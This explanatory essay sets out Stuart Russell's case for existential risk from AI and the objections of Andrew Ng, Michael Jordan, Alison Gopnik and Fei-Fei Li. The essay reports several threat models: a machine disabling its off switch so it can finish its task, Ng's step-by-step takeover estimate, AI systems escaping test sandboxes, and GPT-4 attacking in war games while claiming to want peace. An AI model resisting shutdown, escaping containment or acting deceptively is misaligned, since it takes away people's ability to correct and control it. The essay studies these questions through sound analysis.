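# Berkeley and Stanford Professors Who Rejected the Existential-Risk View of AI

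## The professors, the claim they rejected and the colleagues who endorsed it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Since the mid-2010s, a number of eminent computer scientists, including some at the University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford University, have argued publicly that this risk deserves serious attention. The best known of them at either university is Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li at Stanford, and Michael I. Jordan and Alison Gopnik at Berkeley, were among the equally prominent scholars who rejected the idea that extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, should be a central question about AI.

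The dispute matters outside the universities because hardly anyone who must act on the warning can check it. Legislators and foundation officers have to rely partly on who endorses it. Its supporters and critics had comparable credentials, and some of them had written papers together.

### Russell's argument

Russell set out the argument in full in *If We Succeed* (2022), an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. He begins with how engineers normally build AI, which he calls the standard model. People write down an objective, and the machine searches for the actions that best achieve it. This works well in board games, where the rules define winning, but elsewhere people tend to leave something out of the objective. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean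 up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its container, it scores best by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again for ever, because the designer gave it the wrong objective.

The argument becomes serious when a machine, unlike a vacuum cleaner, can plan well enough to take being unplugged into account. Russell's slogan for this is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) explains the reasoning. If a machine's only objective is to fetch coffee and it is intelligent enough, it will predict that no coffee will arrive once somebody switches it off. The plan most likely to succeed is therefore one that disables the switch first. Nobody has to program in a fear of death, and the machine need not be conscious or hostile. Similar reasoning applies to acquiring resources, since information and freedom of action help with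 almost any objective. The end point is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the system.

The argument has four premises. Someone must build a system that can competently do most of the tasks people do. The system must be an agent, meaning that it pursues a goal over many steps by choosing its own actions. Its designers must get the goal wrong and also fail to make the system accept correction. Russell thinks the standard model makes both failures nearly inevitable in real-world use.

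He was much more cautious about the first. In 2022 he denied that general-purpose AI was close, and thought it "overly optimistic" to suppose that more data and computing power would suffice. Russell and two colleagues argued that a "non-negligible" probability of success in building such systems was enough to justify some research now, as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The insurance analogy is limited because insurers set premiums from long records of fires, and no such record exists here. Rutherford's mistake shows that confident denials can be wrong, but not that this one will be. Russell and his colleagues were also defending only a "modest investment" in research, a much smaller request than putting extinction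 on a level with nuclear war. By June 2026 Russell's own tone was more urgent. In *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026), a German news report, he warned that humanity was losing control of the technology.

Russell also proposes a remedy, and one of the dissenters helped to lay its foundations. He wants machines that remain uncertain about what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence of it. With Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, he worked out the simplest case in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Let *U* be the value to a person of an action that a robot could take. The robot has only a probability distribution over *U*. If it acts at once, the expected value is E[*U*]. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the action and waits, a rational person lets it proceed only when *U* is positive, so the expected value is E[max(*U*,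 0)], which is never lower than either of the other two.

Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6. Acting is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 5, so the robot does best by leaving the switch alone. If the robot were certain of *U*, it would gain nothing by waiting, which is why Russell considers fixed objectives the source of the problem. But the proof assumes that the person is rational. Waiting is worth less if the person might press the switch by mistake, and Russell lists human irrationality among the open problems.

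### What endorsement consisted of

Endorsement here means a recognised expert's public support for the claim that AI poses an existential risk. It took several forms, which did not all commit people to the same thing.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that Russell had drafted and was the first to sign, according to Quanta Magazine's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015). The letter, reproduced in the institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and does not mention extinction, which helps to explain its broad support. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and later one of the best-known critics of extinction warnings, signed it. The passages on systems that avoid shutdown and on superintelligence, meaning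 AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, appear only in the attached research agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. A signature on the letter is therefore weak evidence that the signer believed in existential risk.

Russell's commitment went much further. He founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in August 2016, and Open Philanthropy granted it $5.6 million that month, according to the *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. CHAI's *About* page gives its purpose as preventing "negative and perhaps irreversible outcomes for humans" from machines more capable than their makers. CHAI (2022) listed nine faculty investigators and 18 affiliated faculty, with branches at Michigan and Cornell. Russell made the argument for general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). The *New York Times* ran an excerpt, and the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian*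 named it a book of the year, according to SCAI's *Stuart Russell* profile. He gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021.

The most famous document is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Russell signed it, as did Dawn Song, who works on computer security at Berkeley, and the Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman. The sentence names extinction but gives no probability, date or mechanism, so a signer could accept it while doubting most of Russell's reasoning.

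### Why the names mattered

The statement was only twenty-two words long, too short to include an argument, so it mainly told lay readers who had signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) groups the signatories by credential: people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI and on two of its branches, three winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), and the two most cited computer scientists. This is an appeal to legitimacy, the standing that a claim gains from expert support among people who cannot judge it for themselves.

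Different audiences rely on a professor's name for different reasons. Students often learn the basics of the field from Russell's textbook, so they hear about its future from someone who has already taught them. Funders need somebody competent to spend their money, and a university centre under a senior professor meets that need. Legislators cannot test the warning themselves, but voters may blame them for ignoring people who seemed to know. Jordan gave a sour but plausible account of journalists' reasons in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), an interview for the French newspaper *Libération*. In his account, businessmen are selling the technology, a Nobel laureate is alarmed, a young insider claims to have seen the danger, and no reporter can ignore the story once every other reporter is writing it.

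The effect of the endorsers' names alone is harder to establish. About 300 research groups had applied for safety grants within three months of the 2015 letter, but the money came from Elon Musk, who had signed the letter and needed little persuasion from Russell.

Writing the standard textbook is excellent evidence that a person understands existing AI systems, but weaker evidence that they understand machines nobody has built. In his 2022 essay, Russell thought it likely that over the next decade the field would move away from end-to-end deep learning and back towards systems built on logic and probability. He admitted that few colleagues agreed, and the leading systems of 2026 are still large models trained on huge quantities of human-made data. The dissenters' credentials should be discounted in the same way, but a reader who defers to Russell because he is a distinguished Berkeley computer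 scientist has the same reason to listen to Jordan.

### The four dissenters and their posts

**Andrew Ng** has the loosest university connection of the four. He was an associate professor at Stanford and directed its AI laboratory, but he has worked mostly in industry for more than a decade. He founded and led Google Brain, Google's deep-learning project. The Stanford Daily's *Baidu, Chinese Internet company, hires Stanford artificial intelligence professor Andrew Ng* (2014) reported that he was already on leave when Baidu hired him as chief scientist in May 2014. Stanford HAI's *Andrew Ng* profile now lists his companies, Landing AI and DeepLearning.AI, and describes him as an adjunct professor, a post outside the tenured faculty, so calling him a "Stanford professor" requires that qualification.

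**Michael I. Jordan** held a named chair at Berkeley and is now emeritus. In 2016 the journal *Science* called him the world's most influential computer scientist. At 70 he works full-time in Paris at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, where he heads a chair in markets and learning. He began his public criticism before the move and was still an active Berkeley professor in 2019, when he published his best-known essay on the subject.

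**Alison Gopnik** is the only one of the four from outside computer science. She studies how children learn and has taught at Berkeley since 1988, according to ScienceWriters' *Alison Gopnik*. Her website's *Bio* lists her as a professor of psychology, an affiliate professor of philosophy and a member of the Berkeley AI Research group. She was the first to explain children's learning with Bayesian models, which describe learning as the updating of probabilities. This work gives her a technical background for the debate that most psychologists would lack.

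**Fei-Fei Li** joined Stanford in 2009 and holds its Sequoia chair in computer science. She created ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that helped set off the deep-learning boom. She directed the university's AI laboratory from 2013 to 2018 and took a sabbatical at Google from January 2017 to September 2018, according to the *Fei-Fei Li* profile from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). In 2019 she co-founded HAI, which promotes research guided by AI's effect on people. By 2024 she was on leave from her professorship to run a start-up, World Labs, though Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li* entry noted that she still oversaw the institute.

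Li no longer directs HAI. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* reports that the computer scientist James Landay has led an enlarged HAI since May 2026, while Li co-chairs its advisory council and advises Stanford's president on AI. In late September the chip maker AMD announced that it would buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion in shares and make Li its chief scientist, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026). 凤凰网's *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026) reports that the deal is expected to close at the end of 2026.

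### Colleagues, co-authors and students

In 2000 Ng and Russell published "Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning". Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. Russell's proposed remedy for loss of control grew out of this idea, and his 2022 essay cites the joint paper. He added that the person knows the machine is watching and may try to teach it. He also warned that a machine that watched somebody lose at chess, and assumed perfect play, would conclude that the person had wanted to lose. Because Ng co-wrote the 2000 paper, unfamiliarity with the technical idea behind Russell's programme cannot explain his dissent.

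The professors have other ties to each other and to the endorsers. Jordan supervised Ng's doctorate, and in 2003 they and David Blei published latent Dirichlet allocation, a method for finding the themes in a collection of documents. Wikipedia's *Andrew Ng* entry lists among Ng's students Pieter Abbeel, who later co-wrote the off-switch paper, and Ian Goodfellow, who signed the extinction statement. Jordan wrote a paper in 1991 with Geoffrey Hinton, now perhaps the most famous endorser. Russell and Li have both received funding from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences as senior fellows of its AI2050 programme.

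These connections make it hard to portray either side as outsiders who didn't understand the work. Ng was Jordan's student, so their opinions are not fully independent evidence, although their objections have little in common.

### Four different rejections

Ng first argued that the danger was too remote for anyone to work on usefully, and later that he could see no plausible way for AI to cause extinction. Both are direct objections to the insurance argument, so the dispute is over whether the probability of extinction is negligible and whether early research can accomplish anything. Rapid progress in AI could undermine his position more than the other three.

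Jordan thinks his colleagues are studying the wrong object. Superintelligence, he told Cerf, is "a science-fiction term", and he finds none of the steps in Hinton's reasoning credible. In Schrepel's November 2026 podcast, *Michael I. Jordan on AI's Knowledge Problem*, he argued that a single model "sitting on a hill knowing everything" makes little sense, because people keep much of what they know local for reasons of privacy or competitive advantage. He wants engineers to design systems that connect many people, their data and their incentives. Better test scores for a single model would not refute him, because he disputes that such a model is the right goal.

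Gopnik considers the warning a category mistake because it assumes that the system is an agent. The title of an article she co-wrote for *Science*, "Large AI Models are Cultural and Social Technologies", states her position. A large model lets people use what others have learned, as writing and libraries do, so on this view asking whether it will seize power makes as little sense as asking whether a library will. The objection is strongest against a model that only answers questions, and it needs further support once developers build the model into software that pursues goals over many steps.

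Li objects to the order of priorities, a position she can hold even if extinction is possible. In an interview that 虎嗅网 published in October 2026, she said that what pained her most was seeing schoolteachers and university teachers left behind by the technology, and she called for defences against faked images and video. Like Jordan, she has used the phrase "science fiction", but she used it to tell policymakers what kind of evidence to base rules on. Her view is compatible with a literal reading of the 2023 statement, which asks for reducing the risk of extinction to be *a* global priority among others. The two conflict when money and political attention are scarce, and Li then cannot entirely avoid Ng's question, because how far present harms should come first depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is.

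## Andrew Ng: too early to work on, then too improbable

In the 2010s, Ng argued that dangerous AI was too far off to work on. Since 2023, he has mostly argued that extinction is improbable. Proof that powerful AI was close would refute the first argument, but he could still deny that such AI would kill anyone.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng made the comparison that made his view famous in 2015, when he was chief scientist at Baidu. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not try to stop AI "turning evil" for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". A crowded, polluted Mars might one day be a terrible place, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. He said evil AI was perhaps hundreds or thousands of years away, but that he did not know.

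Ng repeated the line in a Quora answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, which HuffPost republished in 2016. He added "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" and complained that leaders were already misallocating resources to fight "a phantom". On 9 March 2016 he told a San Francisco conference that worrying about "killer robots" was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he was milder that day about committees that studied the danger, which he didn't object to but didn't want to sit on. He was still using the comparison a year later at Stanford's business school, though he softened it to "a little bit like" (Lynch, 2017).

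Hardly anyone could object to Ng declining to sit on a committee, since that is a decision about his own time. He needs much more support for calling the danger a phantom, because that is a claim about how everybody else should spend money.

Ng thought human-level AI was far off because it needed ideas that nobody had yet had. In 2015 he cited machine translation as evidence. Translation systems had processed practically every text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people. He inferred that people learn by a very different algorithm. On Quora he added that almost all the value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which a machine learns from examples that people have labelled, so the supply of labels limited deep learning.

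If nobody knows the missing algorithm, nobody knows what the dangerous machine will look like, so a safety engineer has nothing to work on. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by other researchers, similarly argues that forecasts involve more unknowns the further ahead they reach, until planning becomes impractical. Work done now would therefore mostly be wasted, while other problems need the effort. Ng's usual example of such a problem was people losing their jobs to software.

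Ng's position is more careful than the joke suggests. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum thread about the 2015 interview ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI), one commenter noticed that Ng's real objection was the lack of a fruitful open problem. Ng had not said what a superintelligent machine would want.

### Russell's reply and the lead time

Russell replied in October 2019 with *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He argued that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defence, because nobody could know in advance how long it would take to build. He also thought Ng's Mars analogy was a poor one, because hardly anyone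 is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments were already spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thought a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat.

To judge the disagreement, let *T* be the number of years until dangerous systems exist, and *S* the number of years needed to find a safeguard and get developers to use it. Work on the safeguard has to begin within *T* − *S* years. If *T* is 300 and *S* is 50, the work can wait 250 years and Ng is right, but if both are about 50, it has to start now.

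Ng's admission that he did not know *T* weakens his case. He also wrote on Quora that his group hoped for a breakthrough beyond supervised learning, but that none of them could predict when one would come. Since he could not predict a breakthrough, he could not rule one out for a century. If a safeguard takes 30 years to develop, and there is only a 10% chance that *T* is 30 years or less, there is still a 10% chance that any delay is too long. Russell could make this argument without a short forecast, and he allowed in Scientific American that there were "probably decades" to plan.

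The asteroid analogy leaves out half of what Ng said. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's orbit and estimate its mass, so engineers would know what they had to deflect. Ng complained that AI researchers had no such object to study. The lead-time argument shows that early work may be urgent, but it doesn't establish that the work will be useful. If safety research becomes ten times as productive once researchers can see the machine's design, three years of late work would achieve as much as 30 years of early work, and waiting would do little harm.

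Ng's own career offers some evidence that researchers could do relevant work on telling machines what people want long before today's large models existed. His 2000 paper with Russell was about inferring a reward from behaviour. Developers now tune chatbots with a related technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which infers a reward from people's ratings of a model's answers and then trains the model to score well on it. In *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (2023), Ng gave this technique much of the credit for making chatbots safe. This is only one case, however, and the 2000 paper was not an attempt to prevent extinction. A funder couldn't tell from it how much of the safety research proposed in 2015 was worth paying for.

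The two problems in the Mars comparison also differ in the consequences of starting late. Overpopulation builds up slowly and visibly, so settlers could respond after it began. In Russell's scenario, the machine prevents people from correcting it, and they may not get a second attempt.

Job loss was one of the problems Ng expected to come first. In March 2016 he predicted that AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years", and he suggested paying displaced workers to study. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) describes an event in Las Vegas ten years later, where Ng shared a stage with Hinton and Fei-Fei Li. Ng now thought people had exaggerated the threat to jobs, and he cited a chief executive's survey in which AI had replaced only 1.4% of laid-off workers. The survey is second-hand and is weak evidence about the future. But if Ng is right, the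 urgent problem was much further off than he had believed, which is awkward for an argument that ranks problems by how soon they will arrive.

### From "too early" to "I don't get it"

By May 2023 some of the field's best-known researchers had shortened their forecasts. According to Fortune (2023), Hinton said that superintelligence could be only 20 years away and added, "This is not science fiction." In June, a week after the one-sentence extinction statement appeared, Ng published *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023), a letter to readers of his newsletter. He wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk" of extinction, and he did not mention Mars or centuries. He said he respected Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both signed the statement, and felt an ethical duty to keep an open mind. He promised to consult people who disagreed with him and to report what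 he found.

He and Hinton recorded a conversation that year. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, they discussed the need for AI researchers to reach a consensus like that of climate scientists, since a divided field lets everyone else pick the expert who suits them. They also discussed whether chatbots understand what they write. Hinton thought they did, arguing that a model that predicts the next word has to build up features of the text and work out how they interact, which is much more than counting which words occur together.

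Ng reported back at Halloween 2023 in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, saying he had found the arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". The people he consulted feared that somebody would use AI to make a bioweapon, or that AI would inadvertently wipe out humanity, as people have wiped out other species. He thought their arguments amounted to "it could happen". He wrote that he could not disprove this, any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth would not bring hostile aliens.

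Nobody should have to prove a negative, and Ng may well have heard some vague arguments, but Russell's premises are specific enough for a critic to say which one is wrong. Ng's letter did not discuss the machine's reason to resist being switched off, which is the part of the argument that explains how a badly chosen goal leads to a loss of control.

The exchange with Hinton had turned sour by then. Ng told an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with free, open-source software. Hinton replied on Twitter that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). His reply is a good defense of his own motives, but he could be sincere and still be wrong about the probability of extinction.

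### One in ten million

In his December 2023 *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng recommended a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that breaks an unknown quantity into parts that are easier to guess. For a catastrophe, this means listing the steps it requires, estimating the probability of each, and multiplying those probabilities. Ng used this method to estimate the probability of an AI takeover that leads to extinction within 100 years.

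| What has to happen | Ng's estimate | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity | under 0.1% | Advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm |
| Other leading AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it | under 1% | Companies, universities and others are getting better at identifying AI risks |
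| The rogue system gains the power to kill everyone | under 1% | It would probably have to make the Earth uninhabitable, and safeguards surround the weapons that could do so |

The product is one in 10 million. Ng pointed out that at that rate, the expected wait for AI to cause extinction would be about a billion years. He called the calculation hypothetical and admitted to "debatable assumptions", but still believed the risk was "vanishingly small". He also cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people overestimate the chance of disasters they can easily picture, and thought some AI scientists were doing this.

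Publishing the steps was useful because critics can now say where the estimate goes wrong. Multiplying the figures works only if each figure is the chance of that step given that everything above it in the table has already happened. Developers train the leading systems in similar ways, so a flaw that sends one of them rogue may also exist in the systems that are supposed to stop it. A system clever enough to get past the others is also more likely than an average one to get hold of weapons. Suppose that, for these reasons, the other systems have a 30% chance of failing and the rogue has a 10% chance of gaining the means. Even with Ng's 0.1% unchanged, the total rises to about one in 33,000, which is 300 times his answer.

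The 0.1% is the boldest entry because it has to cover every leading system that anybody builds in a century. If developers produce ten a year, that makes 1,000 systems, each with about a one-in-a-million chance of going rogue in this way. Ng based the figure on the behaviour of systems in 2023, which is weak evidence about systems built in 2090. At the Las Vegas event, Hinton pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had escaped from sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test them. Escaping from a test is far less serious than planning to kill everyone, but these cases suggest that a one-in-a-million standard would be hard to meet.

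An objection Russell made in 2019 also applies to Ng's claim that the systems are "smart enough to know" what people want. Making a self-driving car a better driver does not make it refuse to go to certain addresses. Similarly, a machine can predict that people will object to its plan and still give their objections no weight. Intelligence alone is therefore not enough for Ng's argument, and training must also have given the systems suitable aims. Perhaps it has, and human feedback is an attempt to do that.

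Ng's total covers only one route to one outcome. The table excludes a world in which people survive but can never regain control, which would count as an existential catastrophe. He dealt separately with deliberate misuse, which he considered the main doomsday risk deserving more study. On bioweapons, he appealed to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering: if a tool speeds up a part of the job that takes 10% of the effort, at least 90% of the effort remains. This is a fair point about a competent team that wants to work faster, but it is weaker for someone who cannot do one essential step at all. Help with that step might make success possible, however little time it saves.

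He then asked Congress to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write out catastrophic scenarios and estimate their odds. In 2015 he had not known how to work on the problem productively, but eight years later he had described a research programme and wanted the government to pay for it. He expected the programme to show that most of the fears were groundless, but he had come much closer to Russell's view on whether there was anything useful to do.

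### Asking GPT-4 to start a nuclear war

Ng also tried a small experiment, described in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*. OpenAI's GPT-4 can call functions, so a user can give it a list of actions and let it choose among them. Ng gave it a pretend function that would trigger global thermonuclear war. He then told it to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and pointed out that humans were the biggest cause of them. He tried many wordings, but GPT-4 never called the function. It chose options such as a publicity campaign about climate change instead.

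The result counts against the crudest version of the fear, in which a machine told to cut emissions kills the emitters because nobody told it not to. GPT-4 did not try to kill anyone, even though Ng had not told it to spare people. This deserves serious consideration from anyone who expects large models to follow the literal wording of an instruction regardless of the consequences.

It cannot support a figure as low as 0.1%. If something never happens in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true rate is about 3/*n*. A hundred attempts without a failure would therefore be consistent with a failure rate as high as 3%, and lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts. Even then, the figure would apply only to one model and one kind of request. The request was also easy to refuse because the function's effect was stated openly. Russell worries about a system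 that can plan around its operators, which a single choice from a list of options doesn't test.

Within weeks of Ng's test, Waite (2024), in *AI chatbots are worryingly enthusiastic about nuclear war*, reported on a study in which GPT-4 attacked its opponents in simulated conflicts while professing a wish for peace. No one was in danger in either case, and a war game may invite aggression in a way that a request about emissions does not. But the study makes it hard to treat Ng's result as typical even of GPT-4.

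### A gap of a million times

Ng has not softened since. In his Halloween letter of 2024, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he described takeover scenarios as based "less on science than science fiction". In September 2026, a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic set off a new wave of warnings. Ng told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. In another letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he wrote that he respected people who sincerely feared extinction, though he deeply disagreed with them.

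One of those people is Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter of September 2026, *AISN #81*, reported his personal estimate that the risk of extinction within a decade was above 10%. With 8 billion people alive, a 10% risk amounts to 800 million expected deaths within ten years, averaged over all possible outcomes. Ng's one in 10 million amounts to 800 over a century, or about 80 per decade if spread evenly, so Hubinger's figure is about 10 million times higher for the same period. Ng's figure covers only a takeover, but adding other routes to extinction would have to raise it enormously to close the gap.

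A difference in values cannot explain a gap like this. A programme that cost $1 billion and removed one-hundredth of the risk would save eight expected lives by Ng's estimate, at $125 million each, and a sensible government would spend the money elsewhere. By Hubinger's estimate it would save 8 million, at $125 each, making it one of the best bargains in public policy. Two officials who valued lives identically but used these different estimates would make opposite decisions. People do disagree about values, above all about how much to care for future generations, and someone who cares enough might fund the programme even on Ng's estimate. But counting future people multiplies both totals by the same amount, so one would still be a million times the other.

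Somebody's view of the probabilities has to change. One way to get 10% from Ng's table is to put about 46% in each row. That is about 460 times his figure for a system going rogue, and 46 times each of his figures for the other systems failing and for the rogue system gaining the means to kill everyone.

Both men's numbers are estimates rather than measurements, and even one person's estimates can vary. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives Hinton's personal assessment as more than 50%, although he has also publicly given a range of 10 to 20%.

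Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk, so another well-behaved chatbot would not change his mind or bring him and Ng closer to agreement. Seeing how behaviour changes as systems become more capable would be more useful evidence. An event with a probability of one in 10 million per century is too rare to observe, but a laboratory can measure how often one AI system fails to report another that is misbehaving, and Ng has committed himself to a rate below 1%.

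## Michael I. Jordan: build an engineering discipline, not an artificial mind

Jordan thinks that systems combining data, computers and people already cause deaths without any artificial mind being involved, and that the field should develop the engineering to prevent those deaths. His argument does not depend on how likely extinction is.

He made this case in the essay "Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet". It first appeared on Medium in 2018, according to AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). The *Harvard Data Science Review* published it in its first issue in 2019, with 11 invited comments and a rejoinder by Jordan.

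### The white spots

The essay opens with an ultrasound scan 14 years earlier. A geneticist pointed out white spots around the fetus's heart and told Jordan and his wife that these were markers for Down syndrome and that the risk had risen to one in 20. They could find out for certain by amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb with a needle, but the procedure killed the fetus in about one in 300 cases.

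Jordan looked for the source of the numbers. A British study had established a decade earlier that the spots, which are calcium deposits, predicted Down syndrome. But he recalled, in a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019), that the machine used to scan his wife had a few hundred more pixels per square inch than the British one. He concluded that the spots were probably noise that the older machine would not have shown. When he told the geneticist, she replied that this explained why diagnoses had gone up a few years earlier, when the new machine arrived. The couple declined the test, and the baby was healthy.

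To see how much harm this could do, suppose that ten of every 10,000 fetuses have Down syndrome, and that the old scanner shows spots in all ten and in 190 healthy ones. Ten of the 200 fetuses with spots, or one in 20, then have the syndrome. If the new scanner shows false spots in another 800 healthy fetuses, the real risk falls to ten in 1,000, or one in 100, but doctors who rely on the old study will still quote one in 20. If every woman who hears that figure has the test, the expected number of deaths from testing rises from less than one to more than three.

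Jordan did a rough calculation and came to believe that many thousands of people had received the same diagnosis on the same day, and that some babies had died needlessly. This is an anecdote and an estimate, not an epidemiological finding. The healthy birth proves little either, because 19 in 20 such babies would have been healthy even if the geneticist's figure had been correct. The story is persuasive because the mistake is so easy to make. The study may have been sound, but the geneticist quoted its published risk for an image from a newer, sharper scanner.

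Jordan calls this a problem of provenance, a term from database research for where data came from, what people inferred from them and whether those inferences still apply. He gave another medical example on a podcast, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026). A patient considering an operation hears the survival rate, then learns that the data are ten years old. The patient should become less certain, but classical statistical methods would leave the error bars unchanged. Jordan wants every piece of data to carry a record of its age, and he wants software to widen the error bars accordingly.

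He ranks such failures above the danger from machine minds partly because they are happening now and partly because greater intelligence would not prevent them. A brilliant machine would have given the couple the same wrong answer if nobody had told it that the scanner had changed. But the story alone does not justify this ranking, because even a small chance that AI kills everyone could outweigh needless deaths in many hospitals, and Jordan does not estimate that chance.

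### An artificial chemist and thirty ducks

Jordan complains that people use the term "AI" for three different projects. *Human-imitative AI* is the attempt, dating from the 1950s, to build a machine with human-like intelligence. *Intelligence augmentation* uses computation to extend what people can do, as a search engine extends memory. *Intelligent infrastructure* is his name for large networks of data, machines and people that make decisions, as in medicine or transport, and the white spots were a failure in this third category.

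Jordan's central claim is that success in human-imitative AI is neither necessary nor sufficient for progress in augmentation or infrastructure. The history of other engineering fields supports his claim that it isn't necessary. Civil engineers did not start by trying to create an artificial bricklayer, and chemical engineers did not first build an artificial chemist to design their factories.

In the essay, Jordan uses self-driving cars to argue that matching human ability isn't sufficient. A city full of artificial drivers, each as good as a person, could still have terrible traffic. Jordan expects a good system to look more like air-traffic control, with vehicles exchanging data and something coordinating them.

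He gave a neater example on the podcast, about ducks. Suppose 30 ducks feed on a lake, with 60 handfuls of grain on the left side and 30 on the right. A duck that reasons only for itself goes left, where there is more grain. If all 30 do so, each gets two handfuls and the grain on the right goes to waste. Real ducks tend to split in proportion to the food, so about 20 go left, ten go right, and each gets three handfuls. This split is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no duck could do better by switching sides alone. Making each duck better at finding the richer side would not help, because the problem is coordination.

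The claim about sufficiency is weaker if human-imitative AI succeeds completely, because a machine that could do everything a good engineer does could presumably help design the transport system too. Jordan anticipated this reply in the essay and dismissed it as science fiction, but doubting that the research will get that far doesn't show a flaw in the reply.

Even if Jordan is right on both points, he has shown only that human-imitative AI is a poor route to better hospitals and roads. Companies may build it anyway, and whether it would be dangerous is a separate question. Someone could therefore accept everything he says about chemical factories and still sign the 2023 extinction statement.

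### The invited replies

The replies from Stanford were friendly. The statistician David Donoho went further than Jordan in Donoho (2019), *Comments on Michael Jordan's Essay "The AI Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet"*. He described the achievements of the previous decade as "recycled intelligence". People record how they perform a task, and a machine reuses the record to make new decisions. The machine may score better than people because it does not get tired. But Donoho denied that this was augmentation, since it does not expand what people can do, and he warned that it could give systematically wrong answers. According to Conversable Economist, his example was the spellchecker, which is as likely to add errors to a careful speller's text as to remove them.

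Jordan liked the phrase and adopted it for supervised learning, but he thought it left out systems like AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go. AlphaGo had tried out vast numbers of moves in a simulator and kept those that worked. This concession is important because Russell worries about systems that pursue a goal, and one that learns by trial and error does so and can find moves that no person ever recorded.

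Emmanuel Candès, John Duchi and Chiara Sabatti (2019), also at Stanford, wrote a reply with the same title as Donoho's, in which they were content to call the whole subject "data science". They pointed out that a machine that imitates people inherits their limits. Jordan agreed that this would often be unacceptable, and noted that technology had been useful for seeing beyond the visible spectrum. Duchi had been Jordan's doctoral student, so his agreement with Jordan is not entirely independent evidence.

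Donoho later applied similar reasoning to the extinction warnings. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), written when those warnings were at their height, he called the "AI Singularity" the wrong narrative for what was happening. He attributed the sudden speed of progress to researchers sharing their data and code and competing on common tests. This explains why the field moved so fast, but it is no reason to expect progress to stop before it produces dangerous systems.

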